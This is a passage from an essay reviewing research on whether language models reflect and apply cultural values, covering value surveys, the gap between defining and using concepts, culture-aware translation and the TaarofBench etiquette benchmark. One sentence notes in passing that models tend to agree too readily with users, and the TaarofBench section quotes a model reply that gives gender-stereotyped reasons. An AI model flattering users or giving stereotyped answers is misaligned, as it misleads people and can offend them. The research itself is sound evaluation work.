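| In English, answering as a person of that nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but most of the change had little to do with how the speakers of that language differ from other people. Surprisingly, naming a nationality in English worked best. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report one possible explanation from earlier work: much of the models' knowledge of other cultures may be in English and from an outsider's point of view. This would fit Adilazuarda and colleagues' concern about thin descriptions in training text. Some replies did read like an outsider's. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, one model described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and another began several of its Russian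 answers with "Comrade".

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 country-language pairs. They compared four prompts: the question alone in the local language, a statement that the user comes from the country, an instruction to answer as a person from there, and a request to predict how such a person would answer. They measured distance using Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options and total variation for the rest.

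When asked in English without added instructions or context, GPT-5.4 gave answers at an average distance of 0.34 from people's answers. Asking it to role-play someone from the country reduced the distance to 0.31, and asking it to predict people's answers reduced it to 0.27. Using the local language alone didn't help, and adding information about the user hardly helped. Prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, while Claude did equally well with prediction and role-play. Three of the four models therefore contain information about a country's answers that their role-play doesn't fully reflect.

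Some of the large remaining distance is unavoidable. The 21,008 responses work out at one for each combination of model, prompt, country and question, and a single answer can't match a divided population. The gains were largest on religiosity, gender roles and attitudes to work, and much smaller on trust in institutions and on democracy. Religious differences between countries are common knowledge, so a model could make much of this progress with a rough stereotype of each country.

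### Fluency without a better match

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that write a language better also give answers closer to those of its speakers. They prompted models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the replies. The prompts never named a country, because users seldom mention their nationality, and did not ask for the model's own opinion, because models tend to agree too readily. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour with the share in real survey data.

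Rystrøm and colleagues then fitted a linear mixed-effects regression, which gives each model its own baseline and estimates how the match changes with multilingual ability in each language. For Google's Gemma models, the match improved with ability in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, it improved in English, got worse in Dutch, and showed no clear relationship in the other two. With only three models in each family, the individual estimates are weak evidence. The published version adds a third family, OLMo, whose results they also found inconsistent. Even so, the results cast doubt on the assumption that cultural alignment follows from better language skills.

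They also checked whether the answers were closer to American values than to local ones. This was true of five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Evidently, a model can write good Dutch and still give the ten people it simulated rather American opinions.

### The pull towards the middle

The midpoint problem also appears in real data. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave Hofstede's questions to five American and five Chinese models, and told each to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. For every country, the scores clustered near the middle of almost every dimension. This was also true of the Chinese models, which matched the United States better than China.

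The models' scores were closest to India's. But India's scores are close to the average of all the countries, so a model could match them without having learned anything about India. Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this with a deviation ratio, which divides a country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from the country. The United States had the highest ratio, 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Iran had 0.83, and Bangladesh had the lowest, 0.59.

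A model that ignored the prompt and gave the global average for every country would have a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio is below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, including Iran, Egypt and China, so the models' role-played answers for those countries were further from the truth than the global average would have been.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté caution that absolute scores can't be compared, because the published national scores include constants whose values nobody has reported. They therefore used correlations. Rystrøm and colleagues raise the more basic objection that Hofstede fitted his formulas to people, and that four answers that correlate in people needn't correlate in a model.

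Still, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a similar tendency without relying on absolute Hofstede scores. The models they tested gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, notably social tolerance. Overall, the answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, even when the prompt named another country. People's average answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable differ greatly between countries, with a standard deviation of 0.59 times the mean. The models' answers varied less, with a ratio of 0.10 when only the language changed and 0.29 when an English prompt named the nationality.

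A middling answer, such as 3 out of 5, might express a moderate view. It might also come from assistant training, if raters preferred balanced replies on controversial subjects. The score would then reflect caution about answering and be weak evidence of how much the model values anything.

### Answers that change with the format

If a model holds a value, its answer shouldn't depend on the order of the options. Kabir and colleagues tested this with five models and the ten World Values Survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map. Each model answered as a person from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. When GPT-4o answered in English as a Bangladeshi, it chose the same option as the survey data on eight of the ten questions, but on only four when the options were reversed. DeepSeek-R1 fell from seven to four when answering as a German.

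Kabir and colleagues also let the models answer freely, used GPT-4o to match each reply to a survey option, and concluded that models match a culture better when they aren't forced to choose an option. The evidence for this is weaker. The standard multiple-choice format gave the best result in about 20% of cases in the local languages and 33% in English, but with four formats, any one would come first about 25% of the time by chance. The free answers that didn't fit the options are more interesting. When answering as Germans or Americans, the models sometimes declined to rate the importance of God and called faith a private matter. Many Germans might say the same, but a multiple-choice score can't record that answer.

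In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions that researchers make when they evaluate models with surveys: that alignment is a property of the model and not a product of the test's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They concluded that current survey methods have significant limitations.

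Other studies found more consistent answers. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reports that models expressed similar values on Hofstede's questionnaire when the prompt varied within one language, but not when the language changed. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran each prompt 12 times under slightly different settings, and on average 87% of the answers agreed with the most common one. But repeating a question is an easy test, because a model that always chose the first option on a list would pass it.

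Rystrøm and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts and found the models much less consistent than people. A model's consistency also predicted a good match with survey data better than its language ability did. The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the human figure comes from repeatedly sampling respondents to an ordinary survey, whereas the models faced reworded prompts. People's answers also shift somewhat with wording and order, so instability alone doesn't prove that a respondent has no values. But it does make a small difference between two models, or a single score from a single format, poor evidence about the models' values.

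### What the scales leave out

We would learn little about taarof or wabi-sabi even from perfectly stable answers, because neither survey covers them. The surveys are meant to compare dozens of countries, so people in all of them must be able to understand each question in much the same way, and a question about refusing a taxi driver's offer would make little sense in Oslo. Researchers narrow the surveys further when they adapt them for models. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté kept only World Values Survey questions that mention no country and no culturally specific subject, and Wedgwood and colleagues dropped questions about national parties and local institutions.

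Even general questions are hard to translate without changing their meaning. In German, the survey's question about casual sex became one about frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and in Arabic it became one about sex outside marriage.

Scales such as individualism and power distance summarise broad tendencies, so many different customs are compatible with the same score. Two countries could have the same power distance score although people in one show respect through taarof and people in the other stand up when a superior enters the room. Hofstede's question about moderation comes closest to one of the five concepts, since wabi is partly an attitude to hardship. But a tea master and a Stoic might both rate "having few desires" as very important, so the answer would not identify wabi.

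The assumption that agreement on one issue carries over to another is therefore especially doubtful here. If a model matched Iranians on religion, work and family, that would give us no reason to expect it to insist on paying the driver.

Benchmarks in general cover more than values. In the 105 benchmarks that Wu and colleagues reviewed, social and political relations made up 25.1% of the cultural elements covered, and speech and language 20.9%. Taarof would fit under either heading, but a benchmark can cover both headings without including it. Wu and colleagues also compared existing benchmarks with the findings of an AI safety evaluation in nine Asian countries, and found that the benchmarks missed important biases the evaluation had identified.

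### In defence of surveys

Researchers who use these surveys are aware of most of these problems. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté call it a gross simplification to treat a country as a culture, but defend a bird's-eye view for a study of how language and framing affect many models at once. The same questions work for every country and model, whereas a test built around taarof can't show whether a model represents Iran better than Brazil. Researchers can also easily repeat the questions whenever a developer releases a new model.

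Surveys also supply real population data. The combined World and European Values Surveys that Rystrøm and colleagues used cover 92 countries, with samples that are nationally representative for gender, age, education and religion. In etiquette tests, a small number of annotators often set the standard of correct use. Survey data also show when a minority, say 30% of a country, disagrees with the rest, although researchers lose this information when they reduce each country to an average or a single correct answer.

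This defence is convincing when the question is whether models favour some populations over others. Questionnaires show that models give much the same answer about homosexuality on behalf of countries that disagree deeply about it, and they show this more clearly than any collection of individual examples could. The defence doesn't help with the question of whether a model can use a culture's own concepts.

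### Agreement and holding a value

Most of the agreement in these studies comes from prompts that name a country. Answering well as an Egyptian shows that a model can portray Egyptians, and predicting their answers well shows that it knows about them. Williams's anthropologist could do both without sharing any of their values. Answers to prompts that name no country are better evidence of a model's own values because they show its default behaviour, but in these answers models sometimes speak as people and sometimes as machines.

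Matching a population also conflicts with holding a value. In the invented example, a model could reach a distance of zero by choosing the first option 40% of the time, the second 30% of the time, and so on, but nobody in the country answers like that. A citizen who called religion very important on Monday and unimportant on Tuesday would seem to her neighbours to have no settled view. A model that scored perfectly in this way would be a good substitute for a sample of the population, but its inconsistent answers would make it a poor candidate for holding any one of the population's values.

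A default answer that stayed the same under translation, rewording and reordering would be better evidence. It would show that the model has a settled way of talking about the value, as we would expect if the model held it. But the answer would still be a chosen option, so it would support only a thin evaluation that ignores the model's reasons and how well they fit a situation. When a person says she values generosity, we know roughly how such statements relate to people's conduct, and we discount them accordingly. We can't assume the same relation holds in a model, especially since Kabir and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' multiple-choice answers differed markedly from the values they expressed in free conversation. A model might rate "having few desires" as of utmost importance in all 11 languages and still recommend the matching set of flawless porcelain for the tea room.

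## Experiments that separate knowing a concept from using it

The tea-room example compares a model's statement with a choice that should agree with it. Experimenters can do this systematically by asking a model what a concept means, giving it a task that requires the concept, and counting how often it gets the meaning right but the task wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most general experiment of this kind, which doesn't concern culture. Seven models had to define 32 concepts and then use them. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but they often misused concepts they had defined correctly.

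### Keystone questions

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produces words that don't rhyme, and when asked about the result, it seems to recognise that they don't. Mancoridis and colleagues named this pattern after Potemkin villages, which are facades with nothing behind them.

In their explanation, exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, so a few questions are enough to test understanding. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, and a good question will reveal it. A keystone is a set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept.

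An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant string of text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let c be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any f in H that agrees with c on all of S agrees with c on every string. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with c on all of S but differs from c on some other string. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

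This framework fits haikus better than most culturally specific concepts. It assumes a single correct interpretation, whereas Confucius and the Governor of She disagreed about what uprightness required. The experiment also uses a definition as its keystone, which is reasonable for haikus because anyone who can state the syllable rule can count syllables. This is doubtful for wabi, because a person may be able to define it and still misjudge it, like the people in the *Nampōroku* who disliked damaged tea utensils. A model that did the same would have an application gap, but not necessarily potemkin understanding.

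### Errors after a correct definition

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model had to classify examples as instances of a concept or not, generate new instances under given constraints, and edit examples, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

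Counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. A model that guessed would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 correspond to chance. This means that about 27.5% of the classification answers were wrong. The researchers didn't rescale the other two rates in this way, so classification had the fewest errors despite having the highest reported failure rate.

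The rates also varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generation tasks, while Qwen2-VL failed 62%. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

Another difficulty is that Mancoridis and colleagues defend their comparison with people using examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than the scores of people who took the same tests. This defense is convincing for rhymes but less so for the Reddit posts, because a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might easily disagree with an expert about whether a long complaint contains it.

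A single definition may be too weak a test, so the researchers also simulated a stricter one, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further examples all right than models that had only given a correct definition. Getting all ten right is demanding, since a model that is right 90% of the time would do so only about a third of the time. Still, the result supports the worry that ten correct answers from a model are weaker evidence that it will get the eleventh right than ten from the child in Shiraz.

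The researchers also tested whether models contradict themselves. Each model produced an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether its own example was an instance. On the same doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. None of the other seven models in this test scored above 0.2. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.04 but failed 52% of the editing tasks, so self-contradiction, at least of the kind this test detects, can't be the main explanation for its mistakes.

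In a second, automated procedure, models wrote new questions on topics from a general-knowledge benchmark, answered them and graded the answers. The failure rate, again doubled, was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. In one example, Claude correctly says that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejects its own answer. It may have misunderstood what third cousins are or just miscounted the generations, and the procedure doesn't show which.

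### Inferring a country and ignoring it

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) looked for a similar gap in a cultural setting. Their dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 short conversations, each with an image, for users from ten countries. In one, a customer wants help with a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. He gives his name as Antoine and a phone number in the French format, then asks what temperature the thermometer shows. A helpful assistant would answer in Celsius. Other versions change only the customer's name and number, to James with an American number or Zhang Wei with a Chinese one.

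In CAPRI, the researchers asked each model, in separate prompts, to name the user's country and to answer the user's question with a number and a unit. For the second answer, they scored only the unit. The second prompt told the model to fit its answer to the user's preference and cultural background. CAPRI therefore tests whether a model can apply cultural knowledge when asked to, although the model has to work out which culture is relevant.

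With a single cue, models named the right country about 80% of the time. They chose the right unit 30–60% of the time without any cue, and this improved much more slowly as cues were added. With two cues, they almost always named the right country but still often gave the wrong unit. Even when the user said "I am from France", a smaller gap remained between naming the country and choosing its unit, and Llama 3.2 hardly improved.

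Reasoning before answering helped, and an explicit instruction to infer the user's background first helped more. With that instruction, the best models chose units about as accurately as they had inferred countries, or more accurately. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models were still clearly less accurate at choosing units than at inferring countries. Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for steps that used the user's country to decide the answer. They found such steps in 93% of cases for the largest Gemma model and in 3% for the smallest.

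CAPRI is an easy case because units of measurement are conventions rather than values. A short table gives the right unit for each country, and using it takes no judgement about what is gracious or beautiful. Success on this task is therefore very weak evidence that a model could handle taarof. Failure is more informative, because the subtlety of the concept can't explain it.

There are two reasons not to make too much of these failures. First, to limit costs, the study tested only one proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google designed for speed, and the open models had at most 32 billion parameters. Second, some caution after one cue is sensible, because the first cue is sometimes only a name, and someone named Zhang Wei who lives in Chicago probably wants temperatures in Fahrenheit. That caution is harder to defend when the next cue is a Chinese phone number.

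People don't do this task perfectly either. The researchers recruited annotators who had lived in the relevant country and asked them to play the chatbot. The annotators chose the expected unit 91% of the time, although this figure leaves out people who misunderstood the task or were mostly wrong. The researchers also mixed in conversations with American users as a check, and the annotators got only 75% of those right. People can apparently overlook a cue once they get used to answering one way.

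### Defaults that don't agree with each other

Miao and colleagues also gave the models the final question without the preceding conversation. When asked to name the user's country, the models most often declined. When they guessed, they most often named the United States, and one Qwen model did so 94% of the time. But when they answered the question itself, they mostly used metric units, which most Americans do not use. Prices were the exception, and Gemini gave all of them in dollars.

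How often these units appear in web text explains only part of this. In the text the researchers searched, "USD" appears twice as often as all the other tested currencies combined, which fits the dollar prices. But the models preferred metric units for speed even though about 70% of the speeds in that text are in imperial units.

So these models seem to have separate defaults for guessing a user's country, measuring rooms and pricing chairs, and no single American default determines all their answers. Khan and colleagues questioned whether, in surveys, a model's agreement with a country on one issue predicts its agreement on others. These results are another reason to doubt that it does.

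### When evening begins

CAPRI also includes questions closer to culturally specific concepts. Models had to choose between words such as "afternoon", "evening" and "night" for a picture of a clock, or between "few", "some", "half" and so on for a basket of eggs. People learn the boundaries of such words from the speech around them, and earlier research found that the boundaries differ between cultures. They also differ between individuals, so Miao and colleagues set no correct answers. Instead, they measured how often a model's answer changed when only the user's country changed.

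The answers diverged more as the number of cues grew, and further still when the models first had to infer the user's background. But this divergence doesn't necessarily mean the answers improved. The researchers plotted Gemini's answers for ten clock images from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. The first cue changed "evening" to "night" for users from nine of the ten countries (all but South Korea), and later changes also tended to go in the same direction across countries. If Gemini had been using knowledge of when people in Brazil and Japan say "evening", we would expect the cues to change its answers differently for those countries. It apparently reacted to the cues but made little use of what they indicated about the user's background.

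### Knowing a word and mistranslating it

A translator has to find words that serve the same purpose in another language, which takes more than looking up a meaning. For *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected sentences from novels such as *Anna Karenina*, *Don Quixote* and *The Great Gatsby*, along with published translations. Each sentence contains at least one culture-specific item, such as a dish, festival, institution or idiom. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) scored each translation from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

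Seven of the models also answered multiple-choice questions about what the items meant in those sentences. One Chinese sentence says that women can't be budged once they have made up their minds. It uses the word *xinyan*, whose two characters mean "heart" and "eye". One model correctly chose "stubbornness" from four options as the best translation of the word, but then translated the sentence as "Women are all heart-eyed".

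A model's translation of a sentence scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher for conveying the intended meaning when the model had answered all the questions about that sentence correctly. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, averaged 5.11 when it had and 4.52 when it hadn't. But the models still translated some items poorly even though they evidently knew them, which Yuan and colleagues call a knowledge-application gap.

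A tendency to translate literally may explain part of this. Yuan and colleagues compared the models' ordinary translations with ones made under instructions to stay close to the source wording or to read naturally, and most were closer to the literal ones. Literal translation works for the Yangtze River, which has a standard English name. Place names and other geographical items had the highest scores (5.03 for conveying the meaning), while idioms, slang and allusions had the lowest (4.39). For example, a Chinese expression that mentions medicine but means "beyond hope" was translated as "I was raised without medicine".

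Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how much the models knew, because the right answer is among the options. GPT-4o wrote the questions under instructions to make every wrong option seriously misleading. A model might reject "eyes in one's heart" without being able to come up with "stubbornness" itself. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between recognising a good answer and producing one, which also appears in studies of verbal style.

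The scores are also imprecise. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.42 to 0.49 between two professional annotators. The model judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. A single score of 3 or 5 therefore means little, though averages over many sentences can still be informative.

Yuan and colleagues tried a two-stage procedure in which knowledge of the item guides the translation, and they report that it partly closes the gap. The improvement seems small. On items the models knew, scores for conveying the meaning rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points for three Qwen models and did not rise for Llama 3 8B.

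The researchers also checked whether the worst translations by five stronger models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, were due to chance. Each model translated the difficult sentences twice more. Of the translations that had scored 3 or less for conveying the meaning, 42% to 51% stayed that low on every attempt. Of those that had scored 3 or less for adapting the item to the new readers' culture, 19% to 35% did. So in many of these cases the model could translate better, but not reliably.

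### Supplying the knowledge

Researchers can also give a model the relevant knowledge and see how much it improves. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish. Experts chose about 210 core concepts in each language, covering nine areas including ethics and aesthetics, and the researchers placed these concepts in situations such as art exhibitions and food festivals. Some concepts have no counterpart in the other language. For example, the Chinese *yuan*, roughly a fated bond between people, isn't the same as the Spanish *destino*.

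Without supplied knowledge, GPT-4o had the best average score, 0.41 in Chinese. The models did worst on abstract subjects, averaging 0.05 on metaphysics. They did better in Chinese than in Spanish; for example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.40 in Chinese and 0.25 in Spanish.

Some of these scores are too low to measure knowledge alone. The weakest LLaMA model averaged 0.04 in Chinese, but 20.3% of the questions are true-or-false, so a model that guessed on those and left the rest blank would get about 10% of all the questions right. Guo and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong, and the weaker models may often have failed to give a usable answer.

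The researchers then gave the models knowledge in a weaker and a stronger form. They treated the gain from the weaker form as a sign of how much a model depends on explanation, and the further gain from the stronger form as a sign of how well it integrates what it is told. Scores rose with the amount of knowledge, and the larger Qwen models gained more than the small LLaMA models. More capable models seem better at using an explanation. If the models had lacked only information, we might have expected the weakest to gain the most, since they had the most to learn.

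How much we can learn from such gains depends on what the explanation contains. If we tell a model playing the taxi passenger that Iranians often make offers they expect others to refuse, it still has to notice that the driver has just made one. But if we tell it that this driver wants to be paid, there is hardly anything left to test. An incomplete explanation might even make the model's responses worse, as "refuse the first offer" would in the case of the chief executive.

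### Three explanations of the gap

A model might fail to use a concept because it lacks the knowledge, doesn't retrieve what it knows, or can't use that knowledge to judge a particular case.

If a model misuses a concept because it lacks knowledge, it should also do badly when asked about the concept directly, and it should improve when given the facts. This fits the gains that Guo and colleagues found, and the lower translation scores for items whose meaning a model had got wrong. Missing knowledge may also explain why Llama 3.2 so often chose the wrong unit for users who had said where they were from. But it can't explain errors that follow a correct definition, or why the larger models in CAPRI did so well once they were told to infer the user's background, since that instruction contained no information about France or Celsius.

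The CAPRI result is good evidence that these larger models had the knowledge but didn't use it. The repeated translations also support this, since a model that translates an idiom well on its third attempt must know something about it. This kind of failure is unsurprising given how models learn. A French phone number and a thermometer reading are rarely related in training text, so predicting that text gives a model little practice in connecting them.

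A model may be unable to turn its knowledge into a judgement. This possibility matters most for thick concepts, but these experiments test it least. If McDowell and Sibley are right, recalling even an excellent description of wabi isn't enough to judge a bowl. Most of the tasks here involve units, word meanings or concepts with explicit rules, where a correct statement provides much of what the model needs. Two results hint at a problem with judgement. DeepSeek-R1 failed half of the editing tasks for concepts it had defined correctly, though it seldom contradicted itself. The smaller models in CAPRI still showed a gap between knowing and using when told to reason from the user's background, although they may have followed the instruction badly.

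Researchers could separate failures of recall from failures of judgement by putting the model's own correct definition in the prompt, next to the case it has to judge. Errors that disappeared would have been failures of recall, and any that remained would show that the model couldn't apply the definition even with it in the prompt.

The same model can fail for different reasons on different concepts. It might know about Celsius but fail to recall it when it is relevant, know nothing about *yuan*, and describe wabi well without being able to apply the concept to bowls. A remedy for one of these failures, such as telling the model to reason first, may therefore not help with the others.

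### Does success after a hint count?

Hints differ in how much they leave for the model to work out. "Work out where the user is from before you answer" doesn't mention a country or a unit, so a model that then answers in Celsius has worked out both itself. "Remember taarof" identifies the relevant concept for the model. With "The driver doesn't mean it", the model only has to phrase a polite refusal.

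We judge people in much the same way. Suppose a traveller is about to accept a taxi driver's offer of a free ride, her friend nudges her, and she immediately insists on paying. She knew about taarof and how to use it. But we wouldn't say she had mastered it, because she needed a reminder and may not have one next time.

An operator can put a general hint in a model's standing instructions, so that it applies to every conversation without users having to ask. That may be enough for many practical purposes, but there is a risk of overuse because a general hint doesn't specify when a convention shouldn't be applied. Miao and colleagues warn that too much personalisation can reinforce stereotypes and overlook people who belong to two cultures. A model that always inferred a user's background might keep giving Zhang Wei of Chicago temperatures in Celsius.

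Applying a value only after a hint is weaker evidence that a model holds it, since holding a value begins with applying it unasked. If a model insists on paying the driver only when its instructions tell it to consider the local culture, it has shown that it can apply taarof, but it has not shown that it can notice on its own when taarof applies.

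## Virtues and etiquette in described situations

TaarofBench, a benchmark by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, consists of 450 role-play scenarios set in Iran. The setting is only a weak hint, because the prompt never mentions taarof and the model has to infer whether it applies.

### How a taarof scenario works

A scenario has six parts: a place, a role for the user, a role for the model, some background, something the user says, and an expected response that the model doesn't see. In one scenario, two colleagues are having lunch at a company in Iran, and the user asks, "Would you like to try some of my lunch?" The model plays the other colleague and writes the next line. It should decline at first out of politeness, even if it later accepts.

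Llama 3 answered, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some," and asked what there was. This would be a friendly reply in many offices, but it fails here. GPT-4 was given the scenario, the reply and the expected response, and judged yes or no whether the reply met the expectation. The researchers labelled 50 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 94% of them.

In another version, the colleague offering lunch is a woman. GPT-4o declined, explaining that Iranian norms made it inappropriate for them to share food, "especially given our genders". A judge that checks only for an initial refusal would probably pass this reply, although the reason given has nothing to do with taarof and might well offend her. The reply also treats the model as a man, although the prompt had not given it a gender.

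This is performance without competence, and the researchers tested for it with 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the user's gender. The expected response was the same in both versions, but GPT-4o gave it in 43.6% of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 46.4% and 32.7%. Some research suggests that Iranians use more taarof with women, so a small difference might be realistic, but this wouldn't justify the reasons the models gave, such as that men should pay for meals.

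The expectations cover 30 types of taarof collected from 15 academic and cultural sources. GPT-4 wrote two variations on each original scenario, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the results. Taarof is appropriate in about 70% of the scenarios. In the rest it is out of place, as when a cooking instructor is unsure about a new cake and asks a student to taste it. A student who declined would seem unwilling to help.

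A model that had only learned to refuse things would fail the cake scenario and also many scenarios that call for taarof. In 43.9% of cases, the model has to begin the exchange, for example by hesitating before it asks a favour. In 30.6%, it has to answer the user's taarof with its own, for example by insisting on paying the bill. Sometimes the right response is to give in. In one scenario, a guest who is full has already declined chocolate a couple of times when the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should now accept out of respect, but one non-Iranian participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!"

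The chocolate scenario also shows a limit of the format. Taarof takes several turns, and a person has to judge when to stop refusing. TaarofBench describes any earlier turns and the model replies only once, so the benchmark can't test whether it would manage the whole exchange.

### Models and people on the same scenarios

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five models and gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people. Heritage speakers typically learned Persian from their families while growing up abroad.

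| | Scenarios that call for taarof | Scenarios where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as non-Iranians, probably for similar reasons. Ordinary good manners are enough for some scenarios. All five models did best on gifts, perhaps because people in China, Japan and Arab countries also turn down a gift at first, so training text contains many examples. They did worst on making requests and answering compliments, where taarof requires people to be more indirect and modest than most English speakers would be.

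Another result suggests that the larger models made little use of information about Iranian customs from their training. Removing the words "in Iran" from the prompts hardly changed the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. If these models had been using that information, their scores should have fallen once nothing in the prompt suggested Iran. The country named in the prompt may not have affected their answers, much as it did not affect the models' choice of units in CAPRI. The smaller models depended more on the mention of Iran. Without it, Llama 3's score fell by 11.7 points, and that of Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text, fell by 4.5.

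A developer who relied on a general measure of politeness would miss this problem. Polite Guard, a politeness classifier, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of those replies met the expectation in scenarios that call for taarof. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses this gap as a reminder to check what a politeness score measures.

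### Why Persian helps

The models did much better when the same scenarios were in Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% on scenarios that call for taarof, above the heritage speakers' 60.0%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found the reverse with value questionnaires, where naming a nationality in English worked better than using the country's language. The two tasks may draw on different text. A model can answer a survey from English descriptions of what Iranians value, but the text in which people practise taarof is mostly in Persian. This explanation would also account for the small effect of mentioning Iran in an English prompt, but the researchers didn't test it.

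Persian has many set phrases of courtesy, so GPT-4, the judge, might also approve a reply full of them even if the model hadn't recognised the offer as ritual. The check on 50 replies is too small to show whether GPT-4 judges Persian replies as reliably as English ones.

*TARAZ* (2026), which introduces a set of short-answer questions in Persian, cites the gains to argue that English-only tests rely on translation and don't show real understanding of the other language. The objection is fair if we want to know how well a model serves Persian speakers. However, the native speakers scored 81.8% on the English scenarios, so people who have mastered taarof can apply it in another language. The traveller who tells an assistant about her taxi driver also does so in English. The models seem to have had a good deal of practical knowledge of taarof but used it mainly in Persian conversations. We would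 hesitate to say that a person simply held a value if it guided them in only one of the languages they spoke.

All five models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models people use now, although *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still presents it as a finding about frontier models. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also raised Llama 3's score considerably by training it on some of the scenarios, so the failures they found may not be permanent.

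A later benchmark, introduced in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026), covers Persian superstitions, taboos, wedding ceremonies and etiquette, and tests whether a model can tell genuine taarof from a violation of it. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that TaarofBench is too narrow to assess cultural alignment. TaarofBench can't show how well a model knows Iranian culture in general, but testing a model's command of one concept requires many different cases of it, and a broad benchmark might contain only a handful.

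### Saving face in Japanese

Using a culture's language doesn't always lead a model to follow that culture's etiquette. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate into Japanese five emails from an American employee to a supervisor. The employee asked for more time, declined an evening event, disagreed about a deadline, apologised for wrong data and expressed thanks. Each email affects someone's "face", the public self-image people try to maintain, in a different way.

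The researchers used three prompts. In the first, they asked only for a translation. In the second, they said the email was from an American subordinate to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite tone that followed Japanese norms. In the third, they also explained those norms, including the use of surnames with job titles, honorific language, indirect refusals and frequent apologies. Fifty native speakers then rated how appropriate each translation was in politeness, directness and formality. The averages were 5.52, 5.72 and 5.83 out of 7.

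The second prompt is the most informative because it mentions Japanese norms without saying what they are. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added an honorific suffix. With the second, it switched to surnames. It had evidently learned this convention and could apply it on request, but writing in Japanese was not enough to elicit it. The American email may have made the first name more likely, since a translator normally keeps the name that the writer used.

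The ratings improved by only 0.31 points between the plain prompt and the fullest one, and the difference between the second and third prompts was not statistically significant. The plain translations were already fairly good. Having the same readers rate emails by Japanese employees would help show whether 5.83 is close to the highest score any email would get.

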